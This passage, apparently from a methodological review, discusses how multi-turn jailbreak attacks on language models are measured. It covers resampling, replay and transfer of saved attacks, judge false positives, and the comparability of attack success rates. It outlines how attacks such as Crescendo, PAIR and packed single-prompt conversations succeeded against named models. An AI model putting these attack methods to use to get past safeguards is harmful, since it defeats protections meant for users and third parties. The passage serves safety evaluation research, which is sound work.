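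Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs many different plans. They gave X-Teaming a separate strategy for each of 15 runs. They gave Crescendo a single strategy and set the attacker model's temperature to 1.2, so its runs differed only by chance. Both versions used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, and each run attempted only the goals that earlier runs had failed to achieve. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming gradually caught up.

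Repeated draws from one good plan can apparently work as well as many named strategies. On Llama-3-70B, X-Teaming's opening messages varied slightly more from run to run than Crescendo's, but averaged over all turns, the two attacks' messages varied equally. X-Teaming's different plans seem to have led to similar conversations, which may explain why using many strategies added little. This supports the view that the number of tries matters more than deliberately varying them, though every try also used the target's replies.

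Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The combination beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 targets, all except two Claude models. On Qwen 3.5 Flash it succeeded 65% of the time, against 28% for Crescendo. X-Teaming's flow control moves on only when the judge's score exceeds the best so far, whereas Crescendo's flow control retries only after an outright refusal. Using feedback more closely therefore seems to help when attacks have the same cap of 20 exchanges. But an attack that retries after every weak score probably uses more of those exchanges than one that retries only after refusals, so the combination may also have made more tries.

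### Repetition without reacting

If extra tries explain most of the adaptive attackers' success, an attacker that ignores the replies should also do well with enough tries. Chouldechova and colleagues tested an extreme case by taking 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sending them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B. They sampled 50 replies per request at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on this model with about the same number of tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, but Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree in most cases.

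Chouldechova and colleagues also found a case in which one attack appeared to beat another because it had more tries. A study of Generation Exploitation, a method that varies the target's settings, had reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation had 392 replies per goal (eight under each of 49 settings), and GCG had one. A request with only a 1% chance of success would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an at-least-once success rate for a new attack first show that it beats plain resampling.

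The 83% needs some caution because, as they point out, many of the 160 requests aren't harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and of the ten on political activities, only one clearly asks for something OpenAI's policy forbids. A model that answers such harmless requests hasn't failed. Like the resampling test by Nguyen and colleagues, this one used an old, small model. Resampling helps much less when the chance of success per try is close to zero, and an attacker that can raise that chance by changing its message then has a real advantage.

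Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, removed the conversation instead of the attacker's feedback. They sent the user messages from the 537 human jailbreak conversations in MHJ to four models, first turn by turn and then combined into a single prompt as a bulleted list, a numbered list or Python code. A scoring model rated how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.25 or more counted as a success.

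| Target | Turn by turn | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python code | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues report that packing a conversation's messages into a single prompt outperformed the conversation itself by up to 17.5 points. That figure compares the best result of three packed prompts with one conversation, so the packed prompts again had more tries. With one try each, the packed prompts did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six, including all three on Llama-3-70B. The scoring may also have favoured packed prompts, because the judge scored their long answers to all the messages but only the last reply of each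 conversation.

The even result means that delivering these messages over several turns brought no consistent advantage. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly found that pasting a whole Crescendo conversation into one message changed little. But neither side of the comparison involved reacting to the tested model's replies. The people who wrote the messages had read another model's replies while writing, so the messages already reflect whatever they learned from those replies. The experiment can't show that they would have written equally good messages without seeing any replies.

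### When reading replies hurts

The case for scripts is stronger because some scripts have beaten attacks that react to replies. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a whole conversation in advance. With one attempt per goal, its scripts succeeded on average 80.1% of the time against three targets on AdvBench, a higher rate than several attacks that write their messages live, including Crescendo.

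Feng and colleagues explain this partly by what they call intent drift. In the limerick example, suppose the target responds to the question about comic verse by talking about haiku. A live attacker may follow the change of subject and end up with a haiku instead of a limerick, even though the target never refused anything. An attacker that wrote its last message in advance can't drift this way.

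The script-writing model had already learned from replies before the test began, though. During training, it wrote scripts and ran them against Llama-3.1-8B. Another model scored the final replies for harmfulness, detail and closeness to the original goal, and training made high-scoring scripts more likely. The messages are fixed at test time, but a budget that counts only the messages sent during the test leaves out the many tries with feedback during training.

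Most of the same researchers have since built a version that does read the replies. As Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *SEMA-Auto*, the attacker model writes each message in the light of the conversation and decides for itself when it has succeeded and should stop. Their first attempts at training it failed, because the model soon learned either to stop after one turn or never to stop at all. They solved this by training the stopping decision separately, against a verdict on the latest reply. On AdvBench, with one attempt per goal against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the results were as follows:

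| Attacker | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| New attacker, trained to use replies | 76.0% | 3.0 |
| Best attacker that plans in advance | 54.8% | 7 |
| Best earlier attacker that reads replies | 43.8% | 3.7 |

None of the trained multi-turn attackers had used DeepSeek as a target during training. The results suggest that reading the replies isn't enough, since the earlier attackers that read them did worse than the best planner. An attacker trained to use the replies did much better than both. It sent fewer than half as many messages as the planner, so sending more messages can't explain its lead. This is probably the best available evidence that reacting within a conversation can help.

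The comparison still isn't clean, because the attackers were trained differently. The new attacker can also stop as soon as the target complies, while the planner sends all seven messages and only the last reply counts. Feng and colleagues point out that continuing after a success can push the target back towards refusal. Some of the 21-point gap may therefore come from stopping in time, which depends on the target's reply but not on how well the attacker answers it.

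They also note that many live attacks run a judge after every turn, which can inflate the score just as false alarms do in PAIR's search. The new attacker uses no judge during the test, which removes this source of error.

### The missing control

On weak targets, extra tries can account for most of what adaptive attackers gain. They are enough to explain the rise from 35% to 86% on Llama-3.1-8B and ActorBreaker's gain from its restarts, and PAIR succeeded mostly on its first or second prompt against Vicuna. On targets that resist nearly every opening message, each blind retry has little chance of success. Against such targets, the record of earlier rounds made a large difference in Jain and colleagues' contests. Any part of that record could have been responsible, whether the attacker's own messages, the verdicts or the replies.

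An experiment to find out would use the same attacker model, goals, number of messages and number of fresh starts throughout, and would change only what the attacker sees before writing its next message. With q for its earlier messages, s for the verdicts on them and r for the replies, the three conditions are:

q(k) ~ G( x, q(1), …, q(k−1) )

q(k) ~ G( x, q(1), s(1), …, q(k−1), s(k−1) )

q(k) ~ G( x, q(1), s(1), r(1), …, q(k−1), s(k−1), r(k−1) )

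Success under the top line is B(K) for an attacker that at least knows what it has tried. The middle line adds the value of knowing that a message failed, and the bottom line adds the value of knowing how it failed. None of the studies above includes all three conditions. A fourth condition could show the attacker replies from a different conversation. If these helped as much as the real replies, the benefit would come from having more text to work with rather than from information about the target.

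Each condition needs instructions that fit it, since a mismatch between instructions and circumstances may have distorted the memory experiment. The tester also has to count every message, including repeats. Huang and colleagues measure the budget by the number of unique queries to the target, which suits methods that build a set of test cases. But taken literally, that measure counts fifty copies of one message as a single query and so hides the advantage of resampling. The samples must also be larger than 36 contests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40%, a tester would need about 350 goals in each condition, or somewhat fewer if every condition used the same goals.

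## Whether a saved attack still works

Many fixed scripts are recordings of attacks that once worked, including the human conversations in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks and the scripts that Song and colleagues selected for MultiBreak. A tester who replays them benefits from the original attacker's adaptation without having to repeat it, but only if the attack still works when replayed.

Reproduction means that a saved attack works again on the model where it was found, while transfer means that it works on a different model. A new version of a model counts as a different model, even if it has the same name.

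A saved attack may fail when replayed. An attack with a 10% chance of success may enter the collection after succeeding once, but the next replay still has a 10% chance of working.

### Replaying 62 successful attacks

Jain and colleagues measured both rates. They selected 62 of their 945 contests, each of which met a conservative definition of success and had a complete record of messages up to the point of success. Attackers had won 38 of these against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12 against Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 against GPT-5.4. The researchers sent each message sequence three times to each of the three models, for a total of 558 trials. They sent every message as a new request, as in the original contests, and ended a trial at the first success or when the messages ran out.

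| Attack found on | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 of 36 | 25 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 114 | 6 of 114 | 84 of 114 |

The attacks succeeded in 67.2% of trials (95% interval roughly 58% to 76%) on the model where the attacker had found them and in 11.8% (roughly 7% to 17%) on the other two models.

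The 11.8% transfer rate is an average over six very unequal pairings. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini about as often as on GPT-5.4 itself, and this pairing supplied 26 of the 44 successful transfers. Without it, the rate would be 5.4%. Attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114 trials. But the 38 attacks found on Gemini dominate the average, and if all six pairings counted equally, the transfer rate would be 17.5%.

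The results of the original contests may explain the asymmetry. Two-thirds of GPT-5.4's losses came on two tasks, drafting replies to support tickets and reviewing code. Gemini also lost more than half of its contests on those tasks, but it lost another 24 on three other tasks, where GPT-5.4 lost only 3 of 45 and Opus lost none. If the saved attacks cover a similar mix of tasks, many of those found on Gemini exploited weaknesses that the other models don't have.

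But that can't explain everything. Opus lost 11 of 30 live contests on the ticket and code tasks, yet attacks found on GPT-5.4 succeeded against it only once in 36 trials. Some of the gap may come from the stricter definition of success in the replay. The rest suggests that two models can share a weakness that takes different wording to expose in each.

Testing Opus only with attacks saved from other models would have given a misleading picture of it. Attacks found on the other two models succeeded against Opus in 2.7% of trials, while live attackers succeeded in 7.9% of contests. On Gemini, the saved attacks succeeded more often than live attackers, 40.3% against 16.8%. Saved attacks would be expected to have the higher rate on both models, because each had already worked at least once and the live contests included tasks on which nobody ever succeeded.

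The target saw only one message at a time, so none of these failures can be due to a message that refers to a missing reply. In a conversation with several turns, a replay can also fail for that reason.

### Messages that no longer fit

To test whether whole conversations transfer between models, Russinovich and colleagues took the questions from Crescendo attacks that had succeeded on other models and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. On a political misinformation task, the replayed questions succeeded at least 90% of the time on both targets. On a hate-speech task and a task asking for sexual content, their success rate was sometimes close to zero. Attacks written live for the target did better overall.

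The misinformation task was easy. On every model, the quickest original attack had needed only one or two turns, so the later questions had little to refer back to. The sexual-content task had needed at least four turns wherever the attack succeeded. But the hate-speech task had needed only two or three, so length isn't the whole explanation. Crescendo had also done poorly on that task when it could not backtrack, and a plain replay can't delete a refusal from the new target's history. There was also no successful attack to transfer from some models, including Llama 2, where the automated attack had never succeeded on either difficult task.

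Russinovich and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on transfer, because some of the questions refer to text that only the original model wrote. In the example of the assistant that must not write limericks, the user in the saved conversation asks for three forms of comic verse, and the assistant lists the clerihew, the double dactyl and the limerick. The user then asks for an example of the third one, about a cat. A new target receives the same first question but lists the limerick first and the clerihew third. A live attacker would now ask for the first one, but the script sends the same second message, and the target writes a clerihew about a cat. The judge records that the target resisted the attack, although it did everything the user asked.

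In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) found that such breaks were common in harmless conversations. They took questions that one person had asked another about a text, put them to a question-answering model, and kept the model's own answers in the history. In 100 conversations, 23% of the questions became invalid. Of these, 44% contained a pronoun or phrase that no longer referred to anything identifiable, 39% didn't fit the conversation, and 17% still made sense but now had a different correct answer, as with the clerihew. This last kind is probably the hardest to notice in a safety test, because nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

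A break can happen even when the target answers correctly. In 37% of the cases with an unclear reference, the target's answer was correct but differed from the original one.

If each follow-up message had an independent 23% chance of breaking, a script with four follow-ups would stay intact about 35% of the time. The rate for a current chat model could be quite different, since the 2021 model could only copy its answers from the text. Scripts whose writers never saw any replies should break less often, because those writers had less reason to mention details from a reply.

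Li, Gao and colleagues tried to repair the questions automatically. Their program compared what each pronoun referred to in the old and new conversations, and replaced the pronoun with the original name where the two differed. It flagged 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. This repair can make a script coherent but change the attack, which may weaken it more than leaving the question unrepaired. In the Crescendo experiment with a swear word, naming the word instead of writing "it" almost eliminated compliance.

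In *ComplexIF*, a benchmark for following instructions over several turns, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a gentler repair. While they build a conversation, a model rewrites each planned message to respond to what the assistant wrote. If the rewrite loses the planned request or any number or quoted phrase in its instructions, they send the planned message instead. They then freeze the conversation, and the models under test write only the last reply. A safety tester could use either half of this procedure. Rewriting messages during the test would make it partly adaptive. Freezing the earlier replies would keep every reference to them intact, but the test would then run on a finished transcript.

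Both ways of reusing a conversation can carry over the original model's result. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TurnFlow* on harmless tasks with a simulated user who reacts to the assistant. In one task, a beginner's spreadsheet gradually grows into a system for a large company, and the assistant should notice that nobody could build it in two months. They chose scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation. They then gave each model the user messages from the other's conversation.

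| What the model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Changed verdicts with the model's own recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| The other model's whole conversation, up to the last reply | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0% |

Random variation can't explain most of these changes, because replaying a model's own recording hardly ever changed its verdict. The user messages had apparently adapted so closely to one model that replaying them on another often reproduced the first model's result.

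The averages did not show this. On a matched set of 200 cases, the pass rates were similar, at 35.0% with replayed messages and 36.5% with the live simulated user, presumably because changes in the two directions largely cancelled out. These are tests of helpfulness, and attacks may behave differently. Still, a replay can give the wrong result for individual goals even when the overall rate looks right.

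### PAIR's transfer and defence tests

PAIR's attacks are single messages, so they have no earlier replies to refer to. Chao and colleagues took the prompts that had succeeded on GPT-4 and on Vicuna and sent them to the other models. Their transfer rates count only these prompts, 48 from GPT-4 and 88 from Vicuna, and leave out the goals that PAIR had failed to reach on the original model. To find the share of all 100 goals that a saved set reaches, one has to multiply:

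goals reached = share reached on the original target × share of those prompts that transfer

For Vicuna's prompts on GPT-4, this is 0.88 × 0.27, or about 24 goals in 100. The table gives the published rates, with the number of goals in brackets.

| Target | Prompts found on GPT-4 | Prompts found on Vicuna | PAIR run on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 71% (34) | – | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% (31) | 52% (46) | 51 |
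| GPT-4 | – | 27% (24) | 48 |
| Gemini-Pro | 44% (21) | 25% (22) | 73 |
| Llama 2 | 2% (1) | 1% (1) | 4 |
| Claude-1 | 2% (1) | 1% (1) | 3 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the published results, 65% of the prompts PAIR found against GPT-4 also work on GPT-3.5, compared with 52% of those it found against Vicuna. But saving the Vicuna prompts would cover more goals on GPT-3.5, 46 rather than 31, because there are many more of them. The higher rate for the GPT-4 prompts may also be due more to the goals than to the prompts, since the goals PAIR reached on GPT-4 are probably easier.

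The saved prompts succeeded on almost as many goals as a new search on GPT-3.5 (46 against 51), but on far fewer on Gemini-Pro (at most 22 against 73). However, the new search could try up to 90 prompts per goal, while each saved set had only one per goal. Testers can also select prompts that transfer to other models, as Jailbreak Distillation did by keeping those that worked on several models.

Chao and colleagues also used saved prompts to test defences. One was SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed to stop attacks such as GCG, whose meaningless strings stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in each copy and collects the model's replies. If most replies are refusals, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets one of the compliant replies.

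Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on undefended models and sent the resulting prompts to the same models behind SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 10% of the characters changed. The number of goals reached fell from 48 to 25 on GPT-4, from 88 to 39 on Vicuna and from 51 to 10 on GPT-3.5. These figures are out of all 100 goals, unlike the transfer rates. (The paper prints "48%" beside GPT-4's 25. This is the relative drop, 23 divided by 48, which happens to match the starting rate.)

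The 25 doesn't show how well GPT-4 with SmoothLLM would withstand PAIR, because the attacker model never saw a reply from the defended system. If PAIR had run against that system, it would have kept searching on the 23 goals where SmoothLLM stopped the saved prompt, and it might have found prompts that still work with some characters changed. This is plausible because PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences that stay readable despite a few typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes character changes as only moderately robust against PAIR.

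Access to the defence doesn't help every attack, though. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM also resists versions of GCG adapted to it. The saved prompts can't show whether access would help PAIR.

### Finding the reason for a low replay score

A low replay score shows that the target resisted these recorded attacks. The developer may have fixed the weakness, or the script may have broken. If the target differs from the original one, it may never have had the weakness, or different wording may be needed to expose it.

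*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect attacks as they change, notes that providers train their models on known jailbreaks and that successful attacks then evolve. A detector trained on one month of labelled data became less accurate over the next nine months, although its error rates stayed fairly low.

The first check is to replay the recordings on the original target, if it is still available. If they fail there too, either they were unreliable from the start or something in the test setup has changed. Each recording needs several replays because, at the 67% reproduction rate that Jain and colleagues found, about one replay in three fails even on an unchanged model. Three failures in a row would happen about 4% of the time if every recording had the same chance of working, and more often if some had originally succeeded only by luck.

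The tester should then read the failed conversations, or have a judge mark each message that doesn't fit the reply before it. A refusal suggests the attack at least reached the target's safeguards. A clerihew about a cat, or a question about which item the user means, points to a broken script. It would help to report broken scripts separately from refusals instead of counting both as resistance.

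To confirm a break, the tester can put the original target's replies back into the conversation one at a time, as in the Turn Surgery method of *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. If restoring the second reply makes the attack work again, the script probably broke there. But the restored reply may persuade the target by itself, so this check works best alongside reading the transcript.

If the script is intact and the target still refuses, testers can only find out whether the weakness remains by trying a new attack. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared models before and after safety training. Fixed attack templates succeeded 12.2% of the time against the original GPT-OSS-20B and 4.5% against the trained version, so both looked fairly safe, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers then used reinforcement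 learning to train a new attacker against each version, so that it learned from the model's replies. This attacker succeeded 94% of the time against the original and 1% against the trained version.

To credit a developer with a repair, the tester needs the earlier version of the model. The evidence is good if both the saved attacks and a new attacker succeed against the old version and fail against the new one, with the same budget. For a model from another developer, there may be no earlier version to compare. If a saved attack fails on that model, the tester can't tell whether the weakness was repaired or never existed, though a new attack can still show whether the model is vulnerable now.

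## When two attack success rates can be compared

Anyone who says a developer has fixed a weakness, or that one model is safer than another, is comparing two attack success rates. Defenders of fixed scripts say their tests are better suited to this comparison because they are reproducible. "Reproducible" can mean that a tester can send the same inputs, get the same score or reach the same conclusion again, and a test can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

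### Inputs, scores and conclusions

A fixed script guarantees the same user messages, but the model's full input can still change because chat software wraps the messages in a template, and some templates insert the current date. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for attacking open models, saves every token the model received so that a later tester can spot such changes.

A model can give different replies to identical inputs even when its settings remove randomness. Testers usually run many conversations of different lengths through a model at once, and the standard code for this can change the replies. With that code, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the same 256-token reply in a group as it did alone only 19% of the time. The toolbox's corrected code raised this to 71%. In a multi-turn test, a changed first reply becomes part of the input to the second turn, so only the first turn of a fixed script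 is sure to have the same input every time.

Testers control even less of a hosted model. The provider can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing its name, and may withdraw the old version. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore calls for evaluations tied to a fixed model version.

An adaptive attacker sends different messages in every run, but the procedure (the attacker model, its instructions and its budget) stays the same. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, call their attack reproducible in this sense because it moves through set phases with set turn limits. They ran the whole test three times with identical settings, on six target models and seven goals. By their stricter measure, 28, 29 and 33 of the 42 attacks succeeded (66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6%). A developer who tested an old and a new version of a model once each could therefore see a 12-point difference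 even if both were equally vulnerable. If every attack had a 71.4% chance of success, luck would typically move the rate by about seven points, so the small number of attacks is enough to explain the spread. A set of 42 fixed scripts could also give unstable rates if the target's replies varied at random.

A conclusion can hold even when all the messages change. In the Jailbreak Distillation study, the models ranked in much the same order on two prompt sets that had no prompts in common. But a score that repeats exactly can still support a false conclusion, for instance if the judge makes the same mistakes in every run.

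### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates with survival rates in medicine. If 65% of patients survive with a new treatment and 40% with the old one, the figures are estimates of how the treatments would do among patients in general. Nobody would compare them if one counted survivors after two years and the other after three. An attack success rate likewise estimates an underlying quantity, and four choices determine what that quantity is:

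- The goals are the whole range of harmful requests the tester cares about, of which the test set is a sample.
- The conditions include the attack method, what the attacker knows and what resources it has.
- The success criterion states which replies count as failures of the target. The judge only approximates it.
- The aggregation rule turns the verdicts on individual replies into one result per goal.

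Two attack success rates can be compared if the quantities they are meant to measure are comparable and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity. A larger sample can't make up for the lack of either.

Their main example is the comparison in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG 31%. Let r be the reply to a randomly chosen goal and J the judge's verdict on it, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The two rates estimate

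α(GCG) = P( J(r) = 1 )

α(GE) = P( max[ J(r(1)), …, J(r(392)) ] = 1 )

The maximum is 1 if any of the 392 replies succeeds. (This slightly simplifies the second method. The original study used a separate model to choose one reply for the judge, which Chouldechova and colleagues found lowered the rate only modestly.) Both figures may be correct, but they measure different things, so the gap doesn't show which method is more effective. For a fairer comparison, the researchers could have judged replies to 392 of the prompts in the sequence of 500 that GCG had already produced for each goal.

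Under this framework, two models can be compared without receiving identical messages. If both are tested with the same attacker model, goals, budget, judge and aggregation rule, their attack success rates estimate the same kind of quantity, even though the messages differ.

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even when both models receive identical messages. In the replay experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks found on GPT-5.4 usually worked again on GPT-5.4 but almost never on Claude Opus 4.6. The conditions were unequal because the attacker had developed the messages against GPT-5.4 only. Chouldechova and colleagues treat attacks developed on the target and attacks transferred from another model as different conditions. A fair set of saved scripts should come from models that are not part of the comparison.

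Comparable rates can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define a failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", a precise definition unrelated to safety. The attack goals can also be flawed. In the earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, many of the supposedly harmful requests were acceptable. One warning sign was that models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests without any attack, and 80% or more in some categories.

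A safety test meant to find examples of harmful behaviour doesn't need a comparable attack success rate, because one confirmed example shows that the failure exists, whichever method found it.

### How judge errors change the rate

Suppose each goal gets one attempt and the true success rate is a. The judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures (the false-positive rate). Real successes make up a share a of the replies and failures make up 1 − a, so the expected score is

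E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In the labelled sample that Chao and colleagues used for PAIR, Llama Guard flagged 53% of the jailbreaks and 7% of the harmless replies. With those error rates, the measured attack success rate would be 7% for a target that is never jailbroken, 30% for one that is jailbroken half the time, and 53% for one that is always jailbroken. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 13% and too low when it is above that.

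If the judge makes the same errors on two targets, subtracting one score from the other gives

E(ASR₁) − E(ASR₂) = (TPR − FPR) × (a₁ − a₂)

The targets stay in the same order as long as the judge is more likely to flag a successful attack than a failed one, but the measured gap between them is smaller than the real one. With Llama Guard's error rates, a real difference of 20 points would appear as about nine.

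Attack success rates may rank two targets wrongly if the judge's error rates differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of the replies from each. One system scores 46% and the other 60%. Those figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the first system's real failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe replies, while for the second system it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference, because it is the same for both systems.

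Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often classified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Judge errors can also depend on the attack method. Some attacks add meaningless text that confuses the target, and judges sometimes count the confused replies as successes.

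### Stopping at the first judged success

A judge's false positives inflate the measured attack success rate more when an attacker gets many tries than when it gets one, because false alarms add up. If a target never fails and the judge has an independent 7% chance of wrongly flagging each reply, the chance of at least one false alarm is 7% with one try and about 52% with ten. A fixed script sent once and an adaptive attacker with ten tries could therefore give very different scores for the same safe target.

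PAIR's results on Claude 2 show that the assumption behind this calculation can fail badly. PAIR allowed up to 90 prompts for each of 100 goals. At 7% per reply, the judge would almost certainly have raised a false alarm on nearly every goal, but it raised none. Since no search ended early, the judge must have scored about 9,000 replies. If the errors were independent, even a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would almost certainly have produced at least one alarm.

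The 7% represents only three or four mistakes in Chao and colleagues' small labelled sample. The sample's harmless replies probably included many that engaged with the request, whereas Claude 2 presumably gave plain refusals. In the limerick example, the assistant might refuse, or it might explain the rhyme scheme and quote a line or two. A judge will rarely mistake the refusal for a limerick, but it could mistake the explanation for one. The 52% figure is therefore more relevant to targets that stay safe by answering carefully, and is too high for targets that simply refuse. Repeated tries could make a careful, helpful model look less safe than one that refuses everything.

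Chao and colleagues' test used Claude 2.1, the version whose safe replies had misled the other two judges. A false-positive rate evidently depends on the combination of judge, target and attack, so a tester can't take it from another study.

False alarms can also outnumber real successes. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed. With a true-positive rate of 53% and a false-positive rate of 7%, only about 13% of the flagged replies are real successes. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, the share rises to about 92%.

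*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applies a correction of this kind by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of flagged replies that are real. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered versions of a request, had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed, so it still favours attacks whose successes are easy to recognise. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. This means sending a fixed script more times. An adaptive attack has to continue after an apparent success, which uses more of the budget.

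### Putting different judges on the same attacks

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the success rates of five multi-turn attacks depend on the judge. For the runs with the generous budget, they compared the success rate under each attack's own judge with the rate when three judges had to agree. Two of the three judges give yes-or-no verdicts, and the third rates harmfulness on a five-point scale.

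| Attack | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |

On GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door falls from third place to last, and Crescendo rises from fourth to second. The two attacks that lose most had used yes-or-no judges, which Zhang and colleagues describe as more permissive. Many multi-turn replies fall between success and failure. For example, a target may refuse the last request after giving useful information earlier. Judges differ on which of these replies count as successes.

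Requiring three judges to agree is a strict standard, but it can miss real successes. If each judge independently recognised 80% of the real successes, all three would agree on only 51% of them. Without human labels for these replies, we can't tell how much of the drop for Foot-in-the-Door comes from removing false alarms and how much from losing real successes that one strict judge rejected.

The replies to a fixed script don't depend on the judge, so a tester who changes the judge later can rescore the saved replies and get exactly the rate the new judge would have given. In many adaptive attacks, the judge's verdict determines when the attack retries or stops. With a lenient judge, an attack may stop at a partial success that it could have turned into a full one. The 17.6% therefore probably understates the rate Foot-in-the-Door would achieve with strict judges from the start, and measuring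 the difference would require a new run.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) hid the judges' scores from the attacker, though the judges still decided when a conversation ended. The pilot had five goals and three targets (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2), with one conversation of up to ten turns for each combination. The same three models judged each reply, scoring it from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (a complete and usable answer). A conversation succeeded if at least two judges gave a 4 or higher.

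Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, three of them on the first turn, and all three judges agreed on each success. Most disagreements were between scores of 1 (a flat refusal) and 2 (a softer refusal), which don't affect the success rate. But Owiredu-Ashley reports several turns on which a single judge would have reached a different verdict from the panel. With only four successes, a few false alarms could have doubled the rate if one judge had scored alone. Attacks succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude and one of five with each of the other models. That difference of one conversation is far too small to rank them.

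The pilot and the trials before it also show how a weak attacker can make a target look safe. GPT-4 had refused about 85% of the requests to write attacks, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a Llama model for the task. In trial runs of 30 turns, that model gradually gave up its goal after about 15 turns and adopted the target's friendly tone, and by the end it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Owiredu-Ashley cut the conversations to ten turns and told the attacker to stay on task, but the attacker still refused to write three messages, all in conversations with Gemini. The paper reports this as 3 of 10 possible attack turns, which would be a serious loss, but its averages imply 41 turns across Gemini's five conversations, so the refusals probably had little effect on the result.

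Shen and colleagues use a checklist to handle partial success. Three models from different developers debate each reply and vote on whether it is complete, whether it contains real values instead of placeholders, and whether it gives specific steps or quantities that someone could follow. The lenient success rate counts replies that meet at least one criterion, while the strict rate counts only those that meet all three.

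Across the three runs, the lenient rate ranged from 97.6% to 100%, and the strict rate from 66.7% to 78.6%. In the run with the widest gap, the same 42 attacks gave rates of 100% and 66.7%. The checklist makes this gap easy to interpret because it shows what was missing from answers that passed only the lenient test. Under the criteria Shen and colleagues describe, a complete but purely conceptual answer could pass the lenient test, so a rate near 100% doesn't mean that nearly every attack obtained usable instructions. The checklist also has limits, because the attacker received the scores and checklist results during the attack, and one of the three judges was also one of the six targets.

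### One name, several tests

Even the name of an attack is no guarantee that two studies ran the same test. The following four all call their attack Crescendo.

| Study | Who writes the messages | Most turns | Changes after a refusal or weak reply | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | GPT-4, live | 10 | up to 10 backtracks | a GPT-4 verdict, checked by a second GPT-4 judge |
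| Zhang and colleagues, limited budget | attacker model, live | at most 10 exchanges in total | up to 3 retries per turn | a score on a five-point scale |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | Llama-3.1-8B, live | 8 | up to 2 backtracks | a score above 0.8 from another model |
| Diamant and colleagues | a prepared bank of prompts | 5 | up to 2 substitutions | the correct answer to a multiple-choice question |

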